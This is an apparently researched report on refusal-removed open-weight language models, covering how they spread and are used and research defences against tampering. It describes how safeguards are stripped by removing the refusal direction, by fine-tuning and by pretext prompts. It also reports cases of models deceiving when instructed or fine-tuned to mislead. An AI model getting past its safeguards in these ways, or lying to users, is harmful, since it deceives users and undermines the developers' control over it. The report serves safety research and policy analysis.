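Suppose one person uploads an altered model to Hugging Face, a second compresses it and posts the result under another account, and a third uploads that copy to a different site, from which an application downloads it. If Hugging Face deletes the first upload, the application keeps working. Several companies would have to find and delete every copy to make the model publicly unavailable.

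One of the three large repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, after 10a Labs had collected its data. By then the account had published 936 compressed copies, and 10a Labs reports that further copies of them still exist elsewhere.

The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4, though. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or roughly nine each, while the remaining originals averaged just under two. Popular models are therefore the most likely to survive takedowns, and an obscure model that nobody has repackaged could well disappear from public sites after a single one.

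### What people build with them

10a Labs searched GitHub and identified 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the absence of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

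The number of applications has not grown in step with the number of models. Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, but the acceleration began in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed. 10a Labs attributes it to software that made compressed models easy to install. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of uncensored models. How easy a model is to run may therefore matter more than how many altered models exist.

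These figures don't measure harm, because a repository can sit unused and a single downloaded file can serve thousands of people. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each, so most were probably small personal projects. An application designed for fraud may never have been used to defraud anyone. The figures may also understate use, because the study could not cover private repositories, direct downloads or several Chinese platforms, and competent criminals have little reason to publish their code.

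### How far altered models comply

In July 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of how readily models help with terrorism. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, including two altered copies that anyone could download. One altered copy complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%.

Ordinary models did not reliably refuse harmful requests. Across the whole test, about a third of responses gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers replaced an openly harmful purpose with a claim to be doing research. An altered copy removes the need for a pretext, but for many requests a pretext already works on ordinary models. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed. Each model got one attempt at each prompt with no follow-up, so persistent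 users would probably get more help from ordinary models than these figures suggest.

Refusal matters more in more capable models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on known flaws in a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56.

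In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% of attempts with a cover story, 92% with a technique that requires control over the model's exact input, and 100% by removing refusal from the weights. Each figure comes from 50 attempts.

The altered model still refuses some harmful requests, despite the 100% figure. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that refusals fell from about 90% to 3%, 2% and 12% on three standard sets of these requests. Anthropic found no significant loss of capability.

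Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards on. Vonk points out that only the cover story could be tried on Claude, because Anthropic's interface does not allow the second method and the third requires weights that outsiders do not have. The comparison is therefore better evidence of differences in access than of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

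Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, as Vonk notes, because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to its closed models. Anthropic describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards", but the original refused about nine in ten harmful requests on the standard tests, and Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety work. Both accounts can be true if that work went into refusals that others could remove, and altered versions were online within days.

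So far there is little public evidence of the damage that Anthropic warned about. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. If the attacker runs the model privately, no provider has a record of its use either.

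### Altered models as a product

GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer, so most individuals can't run an altered copy themselves, but they can pay someone who has the hardware. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that a startup in Palo Alto launched a version without refusals on 31 August 2026, within days of the weights becoming available. The startup advertised the model for offensive cybersecurity and for testing other AI systems.

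According to 10a Labs, a company had commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist and was selling access to it before this launch. Hobbyists then made 73 more copies of that model, so the commercial product circulated through the same network as the free ones.

The Palo Alto company can still set limits on use because it hosts the model. It told Wright that its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. These exclusions are narrow and apply only to the company's customers.

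The company also says that its model differs from GLM-5.3 only in refusal. Anthropic's tests support this on capability, but Fafuła's investment experiment suggests that the model's judgement may also differ.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Someone who removes a model's refusals has not necessarily designed it for these purposes, so the policy does not rule out most uncensored models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed.

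In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. On 11 November, two other altered versions were still available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. One was by the same creator. The other came from a different publisher, and its makers said they had built it for offensive cybersecurity and tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one of the three.

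If the rule depends on how a creator describes a model, creators can comply by changing the description without changing the weights. Hugging Face does not seem to apply even that rule consistently. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. This distinction is probably the best argument for enforcement, since takedowns mainly affect people who would use an altered model but not make one.

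### The case for models that don't refuse

People who make and use models with refusals removed have real complaints about refusal. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers objected that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Security researchers need models that will attack systems the researchers have permission to test. Casademunt and colleagues expected removing refusal to also remove most of the censorship from the Chinese models they studied.

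The developer of the automated tool calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, whoever asks the question is responsible. Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made the technique possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

Defenders can also have urgent reasons to want a model with refusals removed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 during an attack on its own systems after a leading commercial model refused to help. The incident is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence for removing them altogether. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's ordinary safeguards already allow help with developing exploits, so a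 defender may need only a model with looser rules.

The defence is strongest for small models and weakens as models become more capable. A model that can only recite public information adds little risk, but one that can find and exploit software flaws on its own can carry out an attack as well as explain one.

### Models altered to deceive

These counts cover only refusal, not how many people have altered a model to make it lie. Researchers have published some such models, including Ackerman's dishonesty-tuned ones. The evidence on uncensored models cannot establish whether anyone has released or used a model altered to lie to deceive the public. 10a Labs documents no such case, but it was not looking for any, and its categories did not include them.

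A keyword search would probably miss models altered to deceive their users. It finds uncensored models because their publishers advertise the change, which users want. A deceptive model is useful only if its users don't know about the change, so its publisher would presumably present it as an ordinary copy or as one with some attractive improvement. Tests of refusal would not expose it either, so an investigator would have to run an honesty test like MASK on each suspicious model.

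There may also be little demand for models with altered honesty, since a fraudster who writes the prompts can tell a model that doesn't refuse to lie to other people. The fraud tools that 10a Labs found probably work this way. Altering the model's honesty is worth the effort mainly when the victim prompts the model directly, for example someone who downloads a free copy and relies on its advice.

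Such a dishonest copy could spread through the same repackagers as any other model. An account that has converted more than 26,000 models is unlikely to have tested each one for honesty.

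## Attempts to make open-weight safeguards resist tampering

Because takedowns leave so many copies behind, researchers have also tried to make models harder to alter. They modify a model before release so that its safeguards survive at least some of the changes a downloader may later make to its weights or activations. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives such changes.

Almost all of this research aims to protect refusal. Some methods train a model to keep refusing after an attack, and others disguise the refusal direction so that an attacker removes the wrong direction. A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so it has less to reveal if it stops refusing.

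### Training refusal to survive fine-tuning

In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and co-authors proposed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), now a standard point of comparison. Kuo, Smith and Yadav explain the method in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). At each training step, the developer simulates a short harmful fine-tuning attack, measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack would do less damage. A second objective keeps the model's handling of harmless text close to the original.

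A later method, SEAM, aims to train a model so that the weight changes that improve harmful answers also make ordinary answers worse. An attacker who keeps fine-tuning the model on harmful data should end up with one that complies with harmful requests but can no longer answer them competently.

Developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In a review, Casper and colleagues found that the best defences withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. The results differ partly because developers choose which attacks to test against, while a real attacker can try many settings and keep whichever works.

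Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test that gives the attacker this freedom. They attacked 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of which used only harmless data, and the ninth altered activations while the model ran. For each model and attack, they searched over 40 settings. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

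An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without that limit, the search sometimes picked models that agreed to every request but had lost most of their ability. In one attack without the limit, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had strengthened and published, and most did no better than the original. The TAR version did best, with its highest harm score 0.12 below the original's 0.88. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of the exam questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from ignoring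 the required answer format.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, with similar results. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' exam scores below 10%, yet average harm after malicious attacks was still 0.70 or more.

The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the tuned defences still left scores of 0.82 or higher. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harm scores, so this kind of training may help people who would otherwise damage a safeguard by accident. It offers little protection against someone who intends to remove refusal and can make a few dozen attempts.

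Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In smaller trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, so larger models seem no harder to alter.

### Simpler changes that the defences missed

TamperBench's nine attacks did not include removing the refusal direction, an edit that needs no fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested whether defences built against fine-tuning also withstand this simpler edit. They had reason to doubt it, because these defences are designed as if an attacker must teach the model harmful behaviour, when models usually have the knowledge already.

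The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests from a set called BeaverTails, along with its accuracy on MMLU before any attack.

| Defence | Complied, no attack | Complied, refusal removed | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

SEAM gave little protection. TAR looks much better, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 20 points, and its advantage is uncertain. In a second experiment with the same model and requests but a different set-up, the TAR version complied 83% of the time after the edit. For HarmBench, another set of requests, the paper gives TAR's result as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

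The compliance rates after the edit also reflect an unusually thorough attacker. Kuo and colleagues produced up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version answered it. A private user who can switch between versions could get those rates, but someone who publishes an altered model has to choose one version, so people who download it should see lower rates. When the team chose a single version in advance, using separate requests, the SEAM model complied with 58% of BeaverTails requests and the TAR model with 6%.

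The paper's remedy is abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which works like TAR but trains the model against a different attack. During training, the developer removes the refusal direction from the model, checks how readily the edited model gives harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely. With the refusal direction removed, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model complied with 93% of harmful requests before ART and 49% after it. ART also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

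Developers can combine ART with other defences. These are the compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the second experiment:

| Defence | After harmful fine-tuning | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each method mainly protects against the attack simulated during its training. ART gives no protection against fine-tuning, and even a model trained with the combined methods complies with two thirds of harmful requests after an attack. Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards will remain open to simple attacks if they suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

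### Planting a decoy

Training against every attack is expensive, and developers must repeat it for each new model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO; Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) instead interferes with the attacker's measurement. To remove refusal, an attacker must first estimate its direction, usually with a difference of means, which subtracts the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. DDO adds a decoy, a large but useless difference between these averages, so that the estimate mostly picks up the decoy instead of the refusal direction.

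The developer rewrites a small number of little-used neurons (the units in a multi-layer perceptron). When a harmful request activates the refusal direction, these neurons add a strong signal perpendicular to that direction. They add almost nothing on harmless requests. The model's other weights do not change.

How far the attacker's estimate overlaps with refusal depends on the relative size of the two signals:

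overlap = (size of the refusal part of the estimate) / (size of the whole estimate)

If the difference between the averages is 4 units long and lies entirely along the refusal direction, the overlap is 1. Adding a 40-unit decoy at right angles lengthens the estimate to about 40.2 units and reduces the overlap to about 0.1. A small overlap does not guarantee that refusal will survive the edit, because later layers may still respond to the change. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula.

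On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DDO cut compliance after the standard form of refusal removal from 85.1% to 1.8%. When an automated tool searched for an effective edit, DDO cut compliance from 88.7% to 18%. The defence takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, and Muhamed and colleagues estimate that it uses 30 to 450 times less compute than the trained defences they compared. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.8%. The share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%, but a further small edit raised it above its original level.

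An attacker who expects a decoy can remove the estimated direction, estimate again on what remains, and repeat. Over eight rounds, this raised compliance to as much as 65%. The best trained defence did only a little better, at 58%. The repeated edits also damaged the model, whose score for conversation quality ended at 5.82 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama.

The 1.8% and 65% figures come from different versions of DDO. One puts all its strength into a single decoy, which works best against a single removal. The other divides its strength among eight groups of neurons, which helps against repeated removals but makes each decoy weaker. A developer has to choose between them without knowing whether an attacker will attempt one removal or several.

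Muhamed and colleagues exclude attackers who fine-tune, and they assume that the attacker cannot get the undefended model. A developer can meet that assumption by applying DDO before the first release. They also suggest that hosting sites could apply DDO to models that users upload, but the originals of many such models are already public, and an attacker could start from one of those.

Their comparisons also show that a defence can work well on one model and poorly on another. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on harmful material become scrambled. With this defence, compliance after standard refusal removal was 1.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but 77.6% on Qwen3-8B. DDO kept compliance below 10% on all six model families in the main test, after the team had tuned it separately for each.

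### Blurring the refusal signal

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a paper from J.P. Morgan, weaken the signal itself instead of adding a decoy. They fine-tune the model so that its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate. For each layer, they measure how far apart the two groups are with

D = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the groups' average positions along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances, which measure each group's spread. If the averages are 4 and 0 and each variance is 1, D is 8. If the averages move to 1 and 0, D falls to 0.5. Scaling down all the activations would leave D unchanged, so the model can't satisfy the objective that way.

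Training lowers D while additional objectives preserve the model's refusals and ordinary answers. Each step trains on the requests that are currently easiest to tell apart.

A model has to distinguish harmful from harmless requests to refuse selectively, so that information must remain somewhere in the model. Brugere and colleagues checked this in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Before training, a random harmful request lay further along the estimated direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, no better than chance, but a different linear classifier could still separate the two groups 99.9% of the time. Removing the classifier's direction did not remove refusal either, which suggests that the classifier tracked the content of the requests rather than the decision to refuse.

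The team compared INSEP with six published defences under five attacks on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Four attacks edited the weights and one controlled the opening of the model's reply. In the table, harm is averaged over attacks and models and runs from 0 to 1. The overall score also accounts for damage to the model. It is the product of 1 minus harm, the worst of three quality measures (coherence, directness, and willingness to answer harmless questions), and the share of MMLU accuracy that the model kept.

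| Defence | Average harm | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.308 | 0.563 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 |

Several defences reduced harm by impairing the model. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its activations, reduced harm to 0.003 on the smallest Llama, but that model refused 86% of harmless questions. AMRA, which hides refusal activations behind random substitutes, often made models incoherent. Both defences would have scored well on an evaluation that counted only harmful answers.

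INSEP had small side effects. On Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU accuracy did not fall, and the share of harmless questions the model refused rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. INSEP performed worst on Mistral 7B, where its overall score of 0.629 was only slightly higher than ART's 0.614.

The comparison probably overstates INSEP's advantage somewhat, because its developers ran the competing methods at their published settings. When they searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breaking improved from 0.459 to 0.763, still below the 0.864 that INSEP had scored without such a search. The comparison also did not include DDO, which came out after the team had run the tests.

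Brugere and colleagues also report that an attacker who measured activations at more places in the text raised the worst harm score on the smallest Llama to 0.328. A longer form of training that covered those places reduced it to 0.133. They note that they did not test an attacker who searches for an entirely new direction on the defended model.

The defences protect much less against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the INSEP version of the smallest Llama had a harm score of 0.717, against 0.727 for the undefended model. All seven defences finished within 0.07 of the undefended score, and four finished above it. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it does not separate good defences from bad ones, but the result also means that an attacker can use it against all seven. INSEP and DDO are best understood as ways to hinder the cheapest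 and most popular method of removing refusal, which could still reduce the supply of altered models if hobbyists did not switch to fine-tuning.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Teaching a model something it never learned takes an attacker more data and compute than removing a refusal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about weapons-relevant biology from a model's pretraining data.

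Their filter has two stages. A program first keeps all documents with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which make up more than 90% of the data. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, can then classify the remaining documents, so that ordinary biology stays in. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of documents.

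The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. They tested the models with biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. On a version of the test that shows the model one answer at a time, which makes guessing harder, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

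The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

This is much better evidence of durability than there is for any of the refusal defences, but it applies only to knowledge that the attacker can't supply. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it could use the passage to answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find such a passage could also read it without a model's help, which limits the added danger.

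The test questions measure factual knowledge, but a real attacker would also need practical skills. The models were small and had not been trained as chatbots. Filtering has to happen before the main training run, so it can't protect existing models. It also keeps the same knowledge from legitimate researchers.

The team also tried replacing dangerous material with false information, expecting a misinformed model to be even harder to retrain. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

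A newer method, described in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), aims to make a model slow to learn a forbidden subject after release. The researchers first train a disposable copy on examples of the subject to find which internal units change most. They then adjust the real model so that those units pass on very little of the signal that fine-tuning depends on. They report that this resists later training better than methods that only suppress what a model already knows. It could complement filtering, which leaves a model ignorant of the subject but still able to learn it.

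### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

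The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot removed material from the later stages rather than filtering the original training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The model probably kept most of its hacking ability because finding and exploiting flaws draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. An attacker might also recover the lost points by fine-tuning the model on hacking material.

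Moonshot deserves some credit for measuring the ability and reporting a result that is not especially flattering. Still, a model that passes 81% of a hacking test is far more dangerous than one that passes 33%. Even after the cut, publishing the higher-scoring model's weights gives anyone who downloads them more hacking ability than Kimi K3 did.

### Whether honesty can resist tampering

Data filtering is the most durable of these defences but the least suited to honesty, though the second claim rests on argument rather than experiment. Lying requires the same knowledge as telling the truth, so a developer can't filter out that knowledge and still have an honest, well-informed model. Removing a fact from the training data, or training on false information about it, would only turn the model's lies about it into mistakes.

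Filtering out examples of deception instead of facts would be difficult, because novels, court reports, history and advice about fraud are full of lies. A model also needs to understand deception to warn people about it. Even without those examples, it might still be able to lie, since a simple lie requires little more than knowing the right answer and being able to give a different one. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability despite the removal of hacking material, which is discouraging because hacking is a more specialised skill than contradicting oneself.

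The methods that protect refusal could in principle protect honesty too. A developer could subtract the honesty direction during training and reward the model for telling the truth anyway, much as ART simulates the removal of refusal. This would need more careful data, because an honest answer depends on the question, while a refusal can be much the same for every harmful request. The developer must also know that the model has the right answer.

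There is very little evidence on whether these defences would protect a model's honesty. Brugere and colleagues list the original evaluations of nine defences, including INSEP, and all nine measured refusal or harmful answers, not honesty. In the nearest test, by Ackerman, an honesty-tuned model partly resisted steering towards dishonesty. Ackerman did not try a newly estimated vector, which the DDO results suggest might work better. Even the version of DDO designed for repeated removals let compliance reach 65% when attackers could re-estimate the direction.

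Disguising the honesty direction could hinder auditors as well as attackers, because both find it in the same way. A decoy that misled someone trying to make a model lie would also mislead someone trying to detect its lies or steer it towards the truth. Auditors could then lose the use of directions like Herbster and colleagues', which help them uncover hidden behaviour. Disguising the refusal direction largely avoids this drawback.

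In INSEP's experiments, the estimated direction no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after training. Another classifier still did, and removing the direction that classifier used had little effect on refusal. If honesty behaved the same way, auditors could still detect lies with a suitable classifier, but neither they nor an attacker could easily steer the model. Nobody has shown that it does. Herbster and colleagues also found that a direction from an original Llama model still worked on fine-tuned copies, so an attacker with an undefended earlier version might get around the defense by extracting the direction from that version.

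A perfect defence against steering would still leave easier ways to make a model lie. Many models lie when a prompt tells them to, so the developer would first have to train the model to refuse such instructions, and attackers already know how to remove refusal. Attackers could also fine-tune the model on false answers. No defence in TamperBench withstood full-strength fine-tuning against refusal, so there is no good reason to expect honesty training to withstand similar fine-tuning.

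A less ambitious aim would be to build a model that breaks down when someone pushes it towards lying, as SEAM is supposed to under harmful fine-tuning. Garbled answers are useless to a deceiver because the victim would notice them. Some steered models already become incoherent at high steering strengths, but Luikham's Llama model stayed mostly coherent while it lied. A developer would therefore have to train the model deliberately to break down.

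Checksums can also protect people from dishonest copies, even when a model's weights do not resist tampering. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the weights changes it. Someone who downloads a model altered to lie does not want the altered version, unlike someone who downloads a model with its refusals removed, who usually does. They can check for changes by comparing the file's checksum with the one the developer publishes. But compressing a model also changes its checksum, and many people run compressed copies made by strangers, for which the original developer has published no checksum.

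## Whether to publish methods that work in both directions

Developers cannot yet stop someone who has a model's weights from steering it towards lying, but researchers can choose how much to publish about steering methods. So far most have published nearly everything, with at most a few sentences about misuse.

### What researchers have said about misuse

Huan and colleagues end their paper with three sentences on its wider effects. They write that their work could reduce misinformation, but that a malicious party might use the vectors "in the negative direction" to mass-produce false information. They don't estimate how likely this is or suggest how to prevent it, and their code is public. Mass production needs a vector less than other misuses do, because whoever wants the false text writes the prompts and can tell the model to lie, and the model they studied usually lied when instructed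 to.

Herbster and colleagues found that their honesty direction still worked on fine-tuned copies. In a forum post about the work, they invited readers to disagree with them on dual use but gave them little to disagree with, because the post's limitations and open questions don't mention anyone subtracting the vector.

Arditi and colleagues discuss this question most fully in their 2024 refusal paper. They reason that people could already remove refusal by fine-tuning. Their method is simpler because it needs neither training nor examples of harmful answers, so they say it "marginally lowers the bar" but does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They expect that risk to grow as models improve, and argue that policymakers need a scientific consensus on how weak current safeguards are.

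### What followed the refusal paper

Two years later, abliterated models outnumbered those altered by other methods, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), which reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior data scientist, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. The law firm Akerman describes a *Financial Times* test in which a journalist used an automated tool to remove Llama 3.3's safeguards in under ten minutes.

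The 2024 statement was right that the method changed little for people who could already fine-tune a model, but it left out what would happen once someone packaged the method for everyone else. The method is easy to automate because it needs no training and no harmful examples, so its simplicity probably mattered more than the statement suggested. People can also apply a published method to every later open-weight model, including GLM-5.3, which is far more capable than anything Arditi and colleagues tested. The marginal risk of a publication can therefore rise long after it comes out.

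It is harder to say how much of this the paper caused. The automated tool appeared 17 months later, and its developer was not one of the paper's authors. In 2023, before the paper came out, co-author Nina Rimsky had proposed looking for a linear refusal direction, and Arditi and Obeso had posted early experiments on a public forum. Someone else would probably have found the direction soon, so the paper deserves less credit for exposing weak safeguards, as well as less blame.

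In November 2026 Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". The article was about whether Hugging Face should allow abliterated models, so Arditi was not judging the decision to publish the paper. Still, his remark sounds less confident than the 2024 statement.

### What someone can do without a direction

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) assessed the risk of open models by comparing it with what existing technology allows. They found too little research to make that comparison properly for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The same test applies to publishing methods that use honesty directions, where the comparison is with telling a model to lie or fine-tuning it to mislead.

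Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues measured both in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025). In one study, they told models to deceive and to keep the deception going. They asked each model trivia, translation and arithmetic questions it could normally answer, gave it an unrelated task, and then asked a follow-up question. The table shows the results when the model's operator, rather than the user, gave the instruction to deceive. Each percentage is a share of the cases counted in the previous column, starting from the questions the model could answer.

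| Model | Deceived at first | Deceived again | Second answer fitted the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 73.1% | 87.6% |
| o1 | 70.5% | 91.1% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.8% | 7.3% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 8.5% | 52.2% |

Llama, the only open-weight model here, almost always lied at first and then usually reverted to the truth. It sustained a consistent lie in 24 of 553 cases (4%), while o1, a reasoning model, did so in 48%. When the instruction came from the user, o1 never complied, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or announced that it was lying.

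In another study, researchers fine-tuned four hosted models to mislead on a single subject, such as geography or music. GPT-4o mini misled on 91.8% of questions about the chosen subject and 4.6% of questions about other subjects. The weakest result was for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which misled on 45.3% of questions about the chosen subject and 4.4% of the others. The researchers used the companies' own fine-tuning services, so training models to deceive in this way did not require open weights.

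The altered models had flaws that might alert a victim. Their answers were unusually terse. Models fine-tuned on misleading trivia also became more toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average toxicity score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.20 to 0.32.

Vaugrante and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered correctly. Some of the modified models may therefore have learned false beliefs instead of learning to lie. Users are misled either way, but if a model believes its wrong answers, an auditor looking for dishonesty in its activations might find nothing.

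### What a direction adds

A direction is no cheaper to use than an instruction, which is free. It takes less computing than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is already cheap enough that its price would stop few people.

In Luikham's tests, steering a Llama model to deceive was not clearly more reliable than telling it to. A vector might add more on an open-weight model that refuses to lie, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but someone could also remove the model's refusals first. An honesty vector would have added little for a cybercrime forum user who, according to NPR, asked how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended the automated tool for removing refusal.

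Steering with a vector is probably less subtle than the alternatives. Ordinary steering pushes every answer towards dishonesty, and users soon stop trusting a chatbot that lies about everything. The fine-tuned models stayed mostly accurate outside the chosen subject, and an operator can instruct a model to lie about one product and answer everything else truthfully.

Steering's most plausible advantage is persistence. It acts on the model for as long as the operator wants, whereas Llama mostly stopped following its instruction after one answer. Herbster and colleagues used steering to keep a model honest over five turns. But steering towards dishonesty in general gives a model no information about which lie it told earlier, and the steering experiments did not measure whether lies stayed consistent across a conversation.

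Instructing a model to lie doesn't help someone who wants to distribute a dishonest copy of it, because the victims will write their own prompts. The best evidence that an honesty direction could help such a person is Ackerman's representation tuning, which outperformed a weak form of fine-tuning and has been public since 2024.

The marginal risk of one more paper on honesty directions is therefore small today. It could grow if developers trained open-weight models to refuse to deceive and found a way to prevent users from removing that refusal. Researchers could make the risk easier to judge by comparing the effect of subtracting the direction with that of simply instructing the same model to lie. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how seriously to take a warning about the negative direction.

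### The 2023 debate

Interpretability researchers argued about publication before the first honesty vectors appeared. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) concluded that there was no general answer. They proposed weighing how much a finding helps alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, against how much it helps people build more powerful AI. Researchers would publish a finding widely if it had little potential to help build more powerful AI, and would first show it to a few trusted people and organisations if it had a lot.

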